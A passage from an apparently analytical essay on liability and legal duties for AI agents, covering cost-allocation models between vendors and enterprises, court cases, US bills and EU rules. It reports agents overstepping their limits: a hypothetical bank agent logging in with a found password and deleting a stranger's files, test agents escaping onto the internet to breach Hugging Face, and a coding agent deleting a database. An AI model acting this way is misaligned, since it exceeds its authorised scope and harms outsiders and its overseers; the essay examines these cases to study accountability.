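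Without the vendor's control, the enterprise control would have saved its owner $12,000, so every enterprise would have bought it. A safer product can therefore lead customers to drop a precaution that outsiders still need. Bargaining between vendor and enterprise won't correct this, because neither of them loses the $12,000.

A fixed division of losses between vendor and enterprise can get both controls built without a special discount or any checking. With the other control in place, the vendor's control prevents $50 million of harm and costs $5 million, so the vendor will build it if it bears at least 10% of the harm. The enterprise's control prevents $20,000 of harm and costs $10,000, so the enterprise must bear at least 50%. Both controls therefore get built if the enterprise bears between 50% and 90% of the harm. But if the enterprise's control cost $19,000, the enterprise would have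 to bear at least 95%, leaving the vendor at most 5%, which is too little for it to build its own control. No split would then get both controls built, even though both would still be worth having.

A rule about conduct can do better. If the vendor is liable only when it has failed to build its control, it spends the $5 million to avoid at least $50 million in claims. The enterprises then bear whatever harm remains and add their own control. The total cost is $35 million. But a court or regulator has to know which control the vendor should have built and whether it worked, and Hirschoff and Calabresi wanted to spare judges that sort of question.

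### Scale and local knowledge

The economic case for having vendors build the controls rests mostly on scale. In the example, the vendor's control costs $5,000 per customer because a thousand customers share it. With fewer than 100 customers, the control would cost more than the harm it prevents. An enterprise building it alone would also spend more than it saves, so nobody should build it. The case for vendors is therefore much stronger for a widely used product than for an agent written for forty hospitals, unless the vendor of that agent can get the control ready-made from a larger platform.

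*Regulating AI Agents* also applies the scale argument to model developers. It argues that stopping an agent from revealing sensitive training data or producing prohibited content is more reliable in the model itself than in overlapping safeguards that every agent builder adds separately. The vendor also knows how its product works, sees failures across many customers and can fix a flaw once for all of them. But a flaw in a shared control also affects all of them at once, so a faulty gateway could let everything through at a thousand enterprises at the same time.

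Enterprises know things the vendor doesn't. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that users best understand how they will use an AI system, and so what happens if it fails, but may not know about failures that companies further up the supply chain have already found. The enterprise's knowledge is therefore a reason to leave some decisions to it only if the vendor tells it about known failures.

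That knowledge matters when enterprises differ in risk. Suppose that 900 of the thousand use the agent for small payments and expect $10,000 of harm a year, while the other 100 expect $910,000. The average is still $100,000. If both controls reduce harm in the same proportions as before, adding the enterprise control to the vendor's saves a low-risk firm $2,000 and a high-risk firm $182,000. Only the 100 high-risk firms should buy it. The total is then $27.8 million, compared with $35 million if all thousand buy it. A vendor or regulator that required the control everywhere would waste $7.2 million a year. To avoid that, it would have to find out which firms are high-risk.

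The enterprise also chooses what the agent does and how widely to use it. The bank can let it draft payments or release them, and can use it for ten suppliers or ten thousand. Shavell classes such choices as activity, as distinct from care. When the vendor pays for all harm and charges a flat subscription, a bank that moves its agent from drafting payments to releasing them raises the vendor's expected losses but not its own bill. Charging more for riskier uses would help, but the vendor would have to know about them.

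### What recent models derive

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build it into their products. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, then each firm negotiates a fee with it and adds its own safety training before competing for customers. Only the firms bear the direct cost of accidents. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model. But it gets only part of the gain in the negotiation, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but they can't arrange this because each negotiates separately.

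In an appendix, the provider is also liable. If a regulator divides a fixed amount of liability between the provider and the firms, safety spending and everyone's profits stay the same, and the provider charges higher fees. This is essentially Coase's result. If it held for agents, much of the dispute over whether vendors or enterprises should be liable to customers would only be about how the cost is billed.

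The result depends on the provider and each firm negotiating the fee and the firm's safety effort together, so that the provider can insist on a minimum level of effort. In the invented example, the equivalent is the discount for a control the vendor can check. If the vendor can't check it, the division of liability matters again. The model also assumes that firms and the provider contribute the same thing, safety training data. A firm's total safety is k + n^ρ, where k is its own data, n is the provider's, and ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's data fits the firm's task less well. A firm can therefore make up for a careless provider by collecting more data. A bank can't make up for a careless vendor this way when its agent runs on the vendor's servers and only the vendor can limit the servers' network connections.

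Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike and that no single accident is catastrophic, and the paper concerns language models in general, not agents. Within those limits, Tsoy finds that adding new liability, rather than dividing existing liability differently, makes safety spending more worthwhile but also lowers the profits that justify it. The first effect is stronger when safety spending can prevent most of the harm.

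Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that where a duty is placed can matter a great deal. In their model, the creator of a general-purpose AI system makes it safe to some level, and a specialist that adapts the system can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which in the simplest version of the model rises with the final level of safety. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

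In an invented example using their formulas, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, the two sides split the revenue equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without any rule, each adds 1, so safety reaches 2 and each earns a profit of 3. If a regulator requires the specialist to bring safety to at least 1.9, the creator can add nothing, because the specialist must then supply the whole 1.9. Safety falls from 2 to 1.9, the creator's profit rises to 3.8, and the specialist's falls to 0.19.

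A stricter rule on both sides reverses this. If the creator must reach 1.2 and the specialist must bring the total to 2.4, safety rises to 2.4 and each earns 3.36, more than they earned without any rule. Each pays for more safety than it would have chosen, but also shares the revenue from the safety the other is forced to add. Laufer and colleagues show that the backfiring occurs under a wide range of assumptions, provided that, without a rule, the creator would have invested something and the specialist would have made a profit.

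Tsoy finds no backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the parties agree on their shares before anyone invests, so the creator can leave the work to the specialist without reducing its own share. In Tsoy's model, the parties negotiate the fee after the provider has invested, and a firm that has to do more of the work itself pays less. Enterprise buyers can negotiate that lower fee only if they can see, before they sign, how much of the work the product leaves to them.

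Both models simplify who is involved. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply Shavell's reasoning to agents more generally and conclude that any party not exposed to a loss will invest too little in preventing it. They add that liability for harm to outsiders cannot work unless somebody can trace the harm to its source. Logs are therefore an economic control as well as a technical one, because liability gives nobody a reason to prevent a loss if the injured outsider can't show which agent caused it.

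*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) uses criminology to map who could have prevented this year's incidents with agents at AI laboratories and at the UK's AI Security Institute. It lists developers, operators, the companies that run test environments and the platforms that the agents reached. It separates responsibility for prevention from blame and legal liability. It doesn't calculate which party could have acted at the lowest cost, but its longer list usefully corrects models with only two parties. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, the cheapest cost avoider may well have been Railway, the hosting company. Neither Tsoy's model nor Laufer and colleagues' includes such a company.

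### Small firms, fast rivals and higher prices

All of this assumes that whoever is liable can pay. Suppose the vendor in the example is liable for all the harm but has only $10 million in assets, making it what lawyers call judgment-proof. Without its control, it faces claims of $100 million and loses everything. With the control, it spends $5 million, still faces claims of $40 million and loses the other $5 million. Its owners lose $10 million either way, so the vendor has no financial reason to build the control.

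*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds that many companies selling AI legal services are young and have little money. By Shavell's reasoning, they will disregard any liability that exceeds their assets. Many also limit their liability in their terms of service. Small enterprises that deploy agents can also face liability greater than their assets, so moving the burden between vendors and enterprises does not necessarily solve the problem. Making a larger company in the chain liable as well would give it a reason to supervise the smaller one, although it might prefer to stop supplying small firms.

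Competition on speed may also discourage vendors from building controls. If a control takes six months to build, a rival can sign up customers in the meantime, and those customers will be hard to win back once they have built workflows around the rival's product. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that developers of the most advanced AI are in a race for market share that distorts their research spending. Safety research also has high upfront costs, and rivals benefit from the results without paying. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, and the article argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes.)

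Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms that use the models to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. This conclusion is compatible with the previous argument, though it looks like the opposite, because the two assume different conditions. In Tsoy's model, safety takes no time to build and accidents hurt the firm immediately, so care gives it an advantage. Care becomes a disadvantage when a control delays the launch and the harm comes later or falls on somebody else, which is closer to the position of an agent vendor whose customers cannot see the control.

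Trout also distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's customers from accidents that hurt other people. The market gives vendors some reason to prevent the first kind, because customers can leave, but much less reason to prevent the second. For example, a bank that loses £8,400 through its agent may change vendor, but a person whose address the agent sent to a stranger is not a customer and has no business to withdraw.

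Vendors would pass the cost of liability on to enterprises through higher prices. If the vendor in the example pays for all harm and builds its control, it needs about $45,000 more from each customer: $5,000 for the control and $40,000 for expected claims. That is less than the $100,000 of harm the average enterprise used to bear, but far more than the $4,000 that each of the 900 low-risk firms would still face with the control in place. Under a single price, many of these firms would stop using the agent, and the vendor would have to charge the remaining high-risk customers more. A vendor that bears liability therefore has to learn how its customers use the product so that it can charge them different prices.

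Leaving the liability with the user can also reduce use before it improves the product. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a firm that makes medical AI and a physician who decides when to rely on it. The AI is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients, and the physician is liable if relying on it leads to the wrong treatment for them. As liability rises, the physician at first uses the AI less for that group. The firm puts more effort into accuracy for those patients only once liability passes a certain point, and use then grows again. If the same pattern holds for agents, modest liability would mostly make enterprises more hesitant to use them, and vendors would improve their products only if that liability were much higher.

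### Controls as a source of market power

Vendors that build controls can also charge for them. In the example, the control costs the vendor $5,000 per customer and is worth $50,000 to an enterprise that has its own control. Building a substitute would cost that enterprise $70,000, so a vendor without competitors could charge nearly the full $50,000. The total cost of harm and prevention would still be $35 million, but up to $45 million a year would move from the enterprises to the vendor. If the vendor sells the control as an optional extra, a high price might also lead some enterprises to go without it.

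An independent company could offer a gateway for, say, $20,000, but only if the agent product lets an outside gateway intercept its actions. A vendor may have a good reason to refuse, since a badly built gateway could leak data or break the agent. It also has an obvious commercial reason to refuse, and a customer would find it hard to tell which reason mattered more.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, analyse a similar conflict over agents that act inside a person's account with an online service. The service can block such agents to protect its systems and other people's data, or to protect its own business, and the technical restriction looks the same in both cases. In their model, the user, the agent's provider and the service all make investments that they can't fully settle by contract in advance.

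If the service may block any agent, users and agent providers invest too little, because the service can later shut them out or demand a share of the gains. If users may bring in any agent, its provider invests too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on the service and on other people. Zhang and Xu favour a conditional rule, under which the service must admit an agent that meets verifiable requirements and may refuse any other. These requirements include authorisation that the user can revoke, records that others can audit, and limits on how fast the agent sends requests. Their simulations show smaller losses under this rule than under either extreme, but Zhang and Xu chose the parameters to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from real disputes. They also don't derive a single best liability rule.

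Similarly, an agent vendor could publish the conditions that an outside gateway has to meet and accept any gateway that meets them. In the example, a $20,000 gateway that works as well as the vendor's would then limit what the vendor could charge, and enterprises would keep at least $30,000 of the $50,000 that the control is worth to them.

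## Liability to people outside the contract

Outsiders take no part in the bargaining between vendors and enterprises. If an agent harms an outsider, they can complain to a regulator or sue, and what they have to prove depends on the kind of claim.

Suppose the bank's agent is trying to match an invoice to a purchase order stored on a small hosting company's server, but the invoice's link to the order is broken. The agent finds an old administrator password in a public document and logs in. While looking for the order, it deletes files belonging to several of the hosting company's customers. The hosting company spends £30,000 on the clean-up. It has no contract with the bank or the vendor, and nobody at either company intended this. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes rogue agents similarly, as software that may simply pursue its assigned goal by methods beyond its authorised scope.

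### Carelessness, defects and hacking

The hosting company's most obvious claim is negligence. Keith (2026), reporting in *Panel* on a discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus, lists the usual elements: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The hosting company can sue both the bank and the vendor. It could argue that the bank gave the agent open internet access when the agent needed to reach only a few dozen suppliers, and that the vendor sold a product with no way to limit that access, or with the limit switched off.

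The hosting company may have trouble recovering damages because courts in the United States and England are reluctant to compensate someone outside the contract for purely financial loss. Courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as damaged property. The company also has to find out whose agent was responsible, which took several days in the Hugging Face case.

This year's incidents help the hosting company on one point. They make it much harder for a vendor to argue that nobody could foresee an office agent using a stranger's password.

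If a human bookkeeper had done the same thing, the bank might have had to pay even if it had been careful, because employers are usually liable for harm their staff cause in the course of their work. But Dickinson Wright points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. The firm thinks this hurts companies, because they can't claim that the software acted on its own. It also protects them somewhat, because a company isn't automatically liable for everything its tools do, so the hosting company would have to show that the bank itself was careless.

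An injured person can bring a product liability claim against the vendor and others who supplied the product, even without having bought anything, but normally not against a bank that only used it. In many American states, a claim about bad design requires proof that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. This requirement should suit complaints about default settings, because an agent that can contact only listed addresses is an obvious alternative. The vendor could reply that the bank was free to make the list itself. The agent must also count as a product, and American product liability mostly excludes purely financial loss.

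To the hosting company, the incident probably looks most like hacking, but intent would be difficult to show. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and a victim who loses at least $5,000 can sue under it. The UK's Computer Misuse Act requires that a person meant to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. Nobody at the bank meant to enter the server or knew the agent was doing so. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a corporation's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, and that an AI system has no intent in the conventional sense.

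Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a way round this. One provision of the Act covers reckless damage, and they argue that testing a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet could be reckless. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), which upheld a conviction over a self-replicating program that spread and did damage without further direction from its creator, and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a carmaker's remote update caused unintended damage.

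Neither case fits an agent very well. That provision covers reckless damage, but only if the access was intentional. Robert Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send its update to the cars. With an agent, the company may not have intended even the access. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

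### An airline, a hiring platform and a chatbot company

The best-known decision against an enterprise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. The airline's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected that argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

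In *Moffatt*, the tribunal based the airline's duty of care on its relationship with Moffatt, who was a customer. The hosting company has no such relationship with the bank. The tribunal also didn't have to divide responsibility between the airline and the chatbot's vendor, because nobody had sued the vendor. People often cite the case as proof that the enterprise answers for its AI, but for these two reasons it supports a narrower conclusion.

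In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is suing a software vendor for alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. He applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. In July 2024 a federal court in California refused to dismiss most of his case. It held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. In May 2025 the court let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and the case appears not to have reached trial.

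Mobley's position is closer to an outsider's, because the employers had bought the software and he had not. But the ruling relies on anti-discrimination laws that define an employer to include its agents, and a negligence claim has no such definition. The reasoning could still influence other courts. If a vendor's product makes the decision, it is harder for the vendor to say that it only supplied a tool. CoSAI's framework similarly gives agent platforms more of the accountability when agents are more autonomous.

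In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal court in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. It also let her pursue claims against Google as a component maker, because she alleged that Google had contributed to the underlying model. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case or an appeals court reviewed the ruling.

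The part about Google may matter most for agents, because if other courts accept it, a model developer could be liable for a defective agent that another company designed and sold. More rulings may come from California, where a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and caused psychological harm. None of these cases concerns an agent that entered a stranger's computer.

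### California's ban on blaming the AI

Air Canada's argument would now fail in California by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The rule covers both the vendor and the bank, but it doesn't settle which of them is liable. Defendants keep every other defence and can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so the vendor and the bank can still blame each other.

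California's general rules then apply. If the vendor and the bank were both at fault, a court can make either one pay all of the hosting company's financial loss and leave the two to settle up between themselves. The hosting company can therefore collect that loss from whichever defendant has the money. Each defendant owes only its own share of damages for things like pain and suffering. The rules give the vendor and the bank little guidance on which of them should have built the missing control.

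### The suits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, is trying to use AB 316 against OpenAI. It sued in San Francisco on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer, or causing access to it, without permission. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

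AB 316 may help LASST less than it hopes. The computer crime law requires the claimant to prove knowledge. If OpenAI says it did not know its agents would enter Hugging Face, it is disputing that knowledge, not arguing that the AI acted autonomously. LASST's better argument is that OpenAI resumed the tests in July after its agents had already reached the internet. That could show that OpenAI knew its agents had been getting out, though not that it knew where they would go.

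LASST must also show that it was injured itself, because it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public on the incident. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that diverted staff time can be enough, so the argument is serious, but such a lawsuit is an indirect way to enforce a hacking law.

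Hugging Face, the company that the agents broke into, has not sued. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that his group acted because the "obvious potential plaintiff" had not, and that he thinks there are "structural reasons" for this. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that OpenAI and Hugging Face worked together to resolve the breach. A victim that does business with AI companies may well prefer cooperating to suing.

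LASST is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, either directly or through its agents. The word "knowingly" could cause the same difficulty in enforcing the order as it does in the claim. LASST also wants changes to what it calls unsafe development practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Specific changes, such as monitoring during every test, would be much easier for a court to check.

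In June, before the break-in, the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's consumer protection law and common law. On 28 September it asked for a temporary injunction. Among other things, the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. That would create a control before deployment, but a single state court would have to decide which guardrails are good enough for a company that operates worldwide.

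The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, doesn't need to show that anyone intended to hack. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said on 25 September he would resist describing agents as actors with wills of their own, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He suggested that the FTC's powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could also apply to AI developers.

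Ferguson added that audit trails had shown the systems carrying out their instructions. That description of the Hugging Face case is incomplete, because OpenAI told the agents to solve hacking problems but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. His conclusion doesn't depend on that point, since a company can be careless with a tool that does something nobody asked for.

The remarks are also a change for Ferguson. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls that in 2024 he opposed an FTC settlement that penalised Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, because its customers could use the tool to write fake reviews. He later had the settlement cancelled as chairman. He still thinks it is too early for new laws. The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Zweifel-Keegan expects that enterprises will need tamper-proof logs of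 who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. An FTC case wouldn't necessarily compensate the hosting company, which cannot sue under the FTC Act.

### Two bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close the gap in hacking law. MeriTalk has described its main provisions. A year earlier, Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, had introduced the broader AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*.

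| | AI Agent Accountability Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Hacking by AI agents | Harm from AI systems in general |
| When the developer is liable | It knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place | The design was flawed, warnings were missing, the product broke an express warranty, or it was unreasonably dangerous or defective |
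| When the enterprise is liable | It knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss | It substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it |
| Who can sue | The US and state attorneys general, to stop violations; developers also face civil liability | The US and state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals |
| Criminal penalties | Yes, with prison for executives, according to Murphy | None described; the bill creates civil claims |
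| Status | Not law by early November 2026 | Not law |

Under the existing hacking law, recklessly damaging a computer can bring up to five years in prison for a first offence if the losses reach $5,000. The new bill would extend parts of that law to companies that run agents.

The developer's test is the more demanding of the two. After this year's incidents, any company that trains a leading model has reason to know that the model can hack, so a case would mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. The designs tested so far, such as FIDES and Progent, could give a court some evidence of what reasonable safeguards are. But an agent often has two developers. In the bank's case, one company trained the model that can hack and another built the product that gave it internet access. The test could plausibly apply to either company.

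The test for operators is harder to interpret. As MeriTalk describes it, the agent has to be reckless, but an agent has no state of mind for a court to examine. In an op-ed, Hawley wrote instead of users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way", and a jury could decide whether a user had done that. The bank was careless to leave the agent's internet access open, but it would probably be reckless only if it had ignored a warning.

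The AI LEAD Act would put much more of the burden on the vendor. A bank that used the agent as delivered, with every permission on, would apparently be liable under the bill only if it intentionally misused the agent. State law would still apply to the bank because, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the Act overrides state law only where the two conflict and allows states to enact stronger protections. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

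Opponents say such laws would slow American companies while China catches up. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed competition with China at a Senate hearing on 30 September. President Trump has also rejected more regulation, saying it could hold back American technology. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects to Hawley's earlier bills on broader economic grounds.

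Hawley replied that liability is an ordinary principle of American law: "If you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He predicted that AI companies would take more care over how they train their agents if they had to pay for the damage (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). The White House prefers a voluntary pledge, which AI companies signed the day before the hearing and Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, objected that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

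The argument about China is reasonable where a rule would delay the training of better models. It is a weaker objection to compensating the hosting company for its £30,000 in costs, because somebody has to bear them anyway. If the hosting company does, it is in effect subsidising the bank and its vendor, neither of which chose to deal with it.

The other main objection is that the bill could punish people who intended no harm. Speakers at the Congressional Internet Caucus panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. The sponsors answer that a company has itself done something wrong if it knows its agent can hack and leaves out reasonable safeguards. That answer is fair for a company that knew, but the bill also covers a company that only had "reason to know", which comes close to ordinary negligence.

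American law sometimes punishes executives without proof of intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rodent-infested warehouse. His fines totaled $250. Prison for an executive who should have known about a risk would be much harder to justify, and the bill would be stronger if it reserved prison for people who actually knew about the risk.

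Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave the senators another option. He sees a place for criminal law but recommends strict liability for AI developers, which means the victim need not prove carelessness. The developer would owe money whatever it knew, so a court would not have to look for anyone's intent. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a narrower version, with strict liability for developers and some deployers when AI contributes to attacks on critical infrastructure or to harm from weapons such as biological ones. A small hosting company would probably not count as critical infrastructure.

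Basing liability on what a vendor knew could also discourage useful work. A vendor that tests its model for hacking ability, or searches its old records for break-ins as Anthropic did, creates evidence that it knew about the danger. The words "reason to know" reduce this problem, because a company can't escape liability simply by not testing. A lawyer might still advise against publishing the results.

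### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. It was unclear whether the older rules covered software. The new rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. They apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

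The injured person has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose that evidence, if the product violated mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can then try to disprove what the court has presumed.

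A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Vendors lose this defence if the defect comes from a software update under their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. For example, a vendor may be liable if it could fix a weakness to a new kind of prompt injection but doesn't. The directive doesn't itself require updates, and a vendor isn't responsible for an update that the customer failed to install.

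If the agent was defective, a bad setting chosen by the bank doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the injured person. The vendor has to pay and then try to recover some of the money from the bank. A contract between the vendor and the bank cannot take away the injured person's claim. A bank that only uses the product is normally outside the directive, but a bank that builds its own agent, or substantially modifies an existing one, can count as the manufacturer.

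Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. Property and data used only for business don't count. The hosting company therefore cannot claim, but one of its customers who lost family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them. The directive excludes loss of privacy, so the person whose home address the bank's agent sent to a stranger would have to use EU data protection law.

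Each member state must write the directive into its own law by the same date in December. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company there, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Agents already on the market stay under the older rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make them a new product. The UK is no longer bound by EU law and still uses its 1987 Act, which was based on the older directive.

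A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people sue an enterprise for carelessness. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. A claim against a bank that only used the agent therefore still depends mostly on national law, while someone suing the vendor can rely on the new presumptions.

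### What the threat of a lawsuit can achieve beforehand

The threat of liability can lead a company to add a control even without a final judgment. Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, after her son died. In November 2025, before the case settled, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators and politicians were also pressing the company, so the lawsuit wasn't the only cause.

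The delay is a bigger problem for agents because the products change quickly. Mobley filed his case in February 2023, before most companies had any agents. A vendor choosing default settings today can't learn much from a ruling that may come in 2029. If a case settles privately, other vendors learn little about what they should have built.

Vendors and banks can act before the courts do, since their lawyers will tell them how courts are likely to rule. But that advice doesn't always lead them to build a control. Cohen and colleagues recommend that companies document every decision about guardrails before making it, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. A vendor could follow this advice with a careful memo on why its agent needs open internet access. The memo would be useful to a court afterwards, but it wouldn't have protected the hosting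 company's files.

The threat of liability is most likely to work when a large vendor can foresee the harm, the victim can trace it, and a cheap fix exists. Default network limits on a widely used agent meet most of those conditions. After this year's break-ins, a vendor that still ships such an agent with the limits off will struggle to defend that choice to a jury. The threat has little effect when each victim loses a small amount or suffers a loss that the law doesn't recognise, as when an agent leaks a thousand home addresses.

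A court in a negligence or design case also has to decide what the company should have built, usually years later and with experts on both sides. A specific legal duty would make that easier. Under the EU directive, a court must presume that an agent was defective if the injured person shows that it violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, but this helps only once such a rule has been written.

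## Legal duties to build controls before deployment

Under liability law, a vendor can ship an agent with open internet access and pay later if the agent damages somebody's server. A duty to build a control applies from the day the product goes on sale, so a regulator can order the vendor to add a network limit or withdraw the product even if the agent has never harmed anyone. But to impose such a duty, lawmakers have to decide in advance which products need a control, what it should do and which company has to supply it.

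The European Union has written the most detailed legal duties to build controls before deployment. Many of them don't apply yet, and the strictest would not cover an agent that pays invoices.

### What the EU AI Act asks of vendors and enterprises

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. In the Act, a vendor that supplies an AI system under its own name is a "provider", and an enterprise such as the bank is a "deployer". It covers anyone who sells AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

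The Act's main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety-related parts of products such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems for listed uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Paying suppliers is not a listed use. But if the bank had an agent assess individuals' loan applications, that agent would normally count as high-risk. The table shows how the Act would divide the work on such an agent.

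| Subject | Vendor (provider) | Bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Finds and reduces risks throughout the system's life, by design where feasible | No equivalent duty |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Builds automatic logging | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Makes the system possible to understand, override and stop | Assigns competent people with the authority to act |
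| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Achieves an "appropriate level" of each and states the accuracy | No equivalent duty |
| Use (Article 26) | Supplies instructions | Follows them, monitors the system, suspends it if it poses a risk |
| Effect on people's rights (Article 27) | Supplies information | Assesses the effect before first use |

Article 9 comes closest to requiring vendors to ship agents with containment built in. The vendor has to remove risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for the risks that remain, and inform the customer. The article covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this leaves out harms that emerge only when an agent interacts with the world. The gap is real for unexpected behaviour, but a vendor could hardly use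 it to excuse a missing limit on network access, because setting such a limit is an ordinary design choice.

Article 15 is harder to apply to agents. Its accuracy requirement suits a system that sorts images, where each answer is right or wrong, but there may be no single correct answer when an agent has to balance several aims. Its robustness requirement is more useful because it includes backup and fail-safe plans, but it mostly concerns technical faults. An agent that pursues its task by means nobody intended may have no such fault. The article also requires protection against outsiders who try to change how a system behaves. This probably covers prompt injection, though lawmakers wrote the text before agents were common.

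Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to stop it in "a safe state". *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this may not always be possible with agents. An automatic stop switch needs a trigger specified in advance, and stopping an agent doesn't undo irreversible actions. Irreversibility is the more serious problem for the bank, which can't retrieve payments that have gone out. This is a good reason to put controls before the payment as well as a stop button after it.

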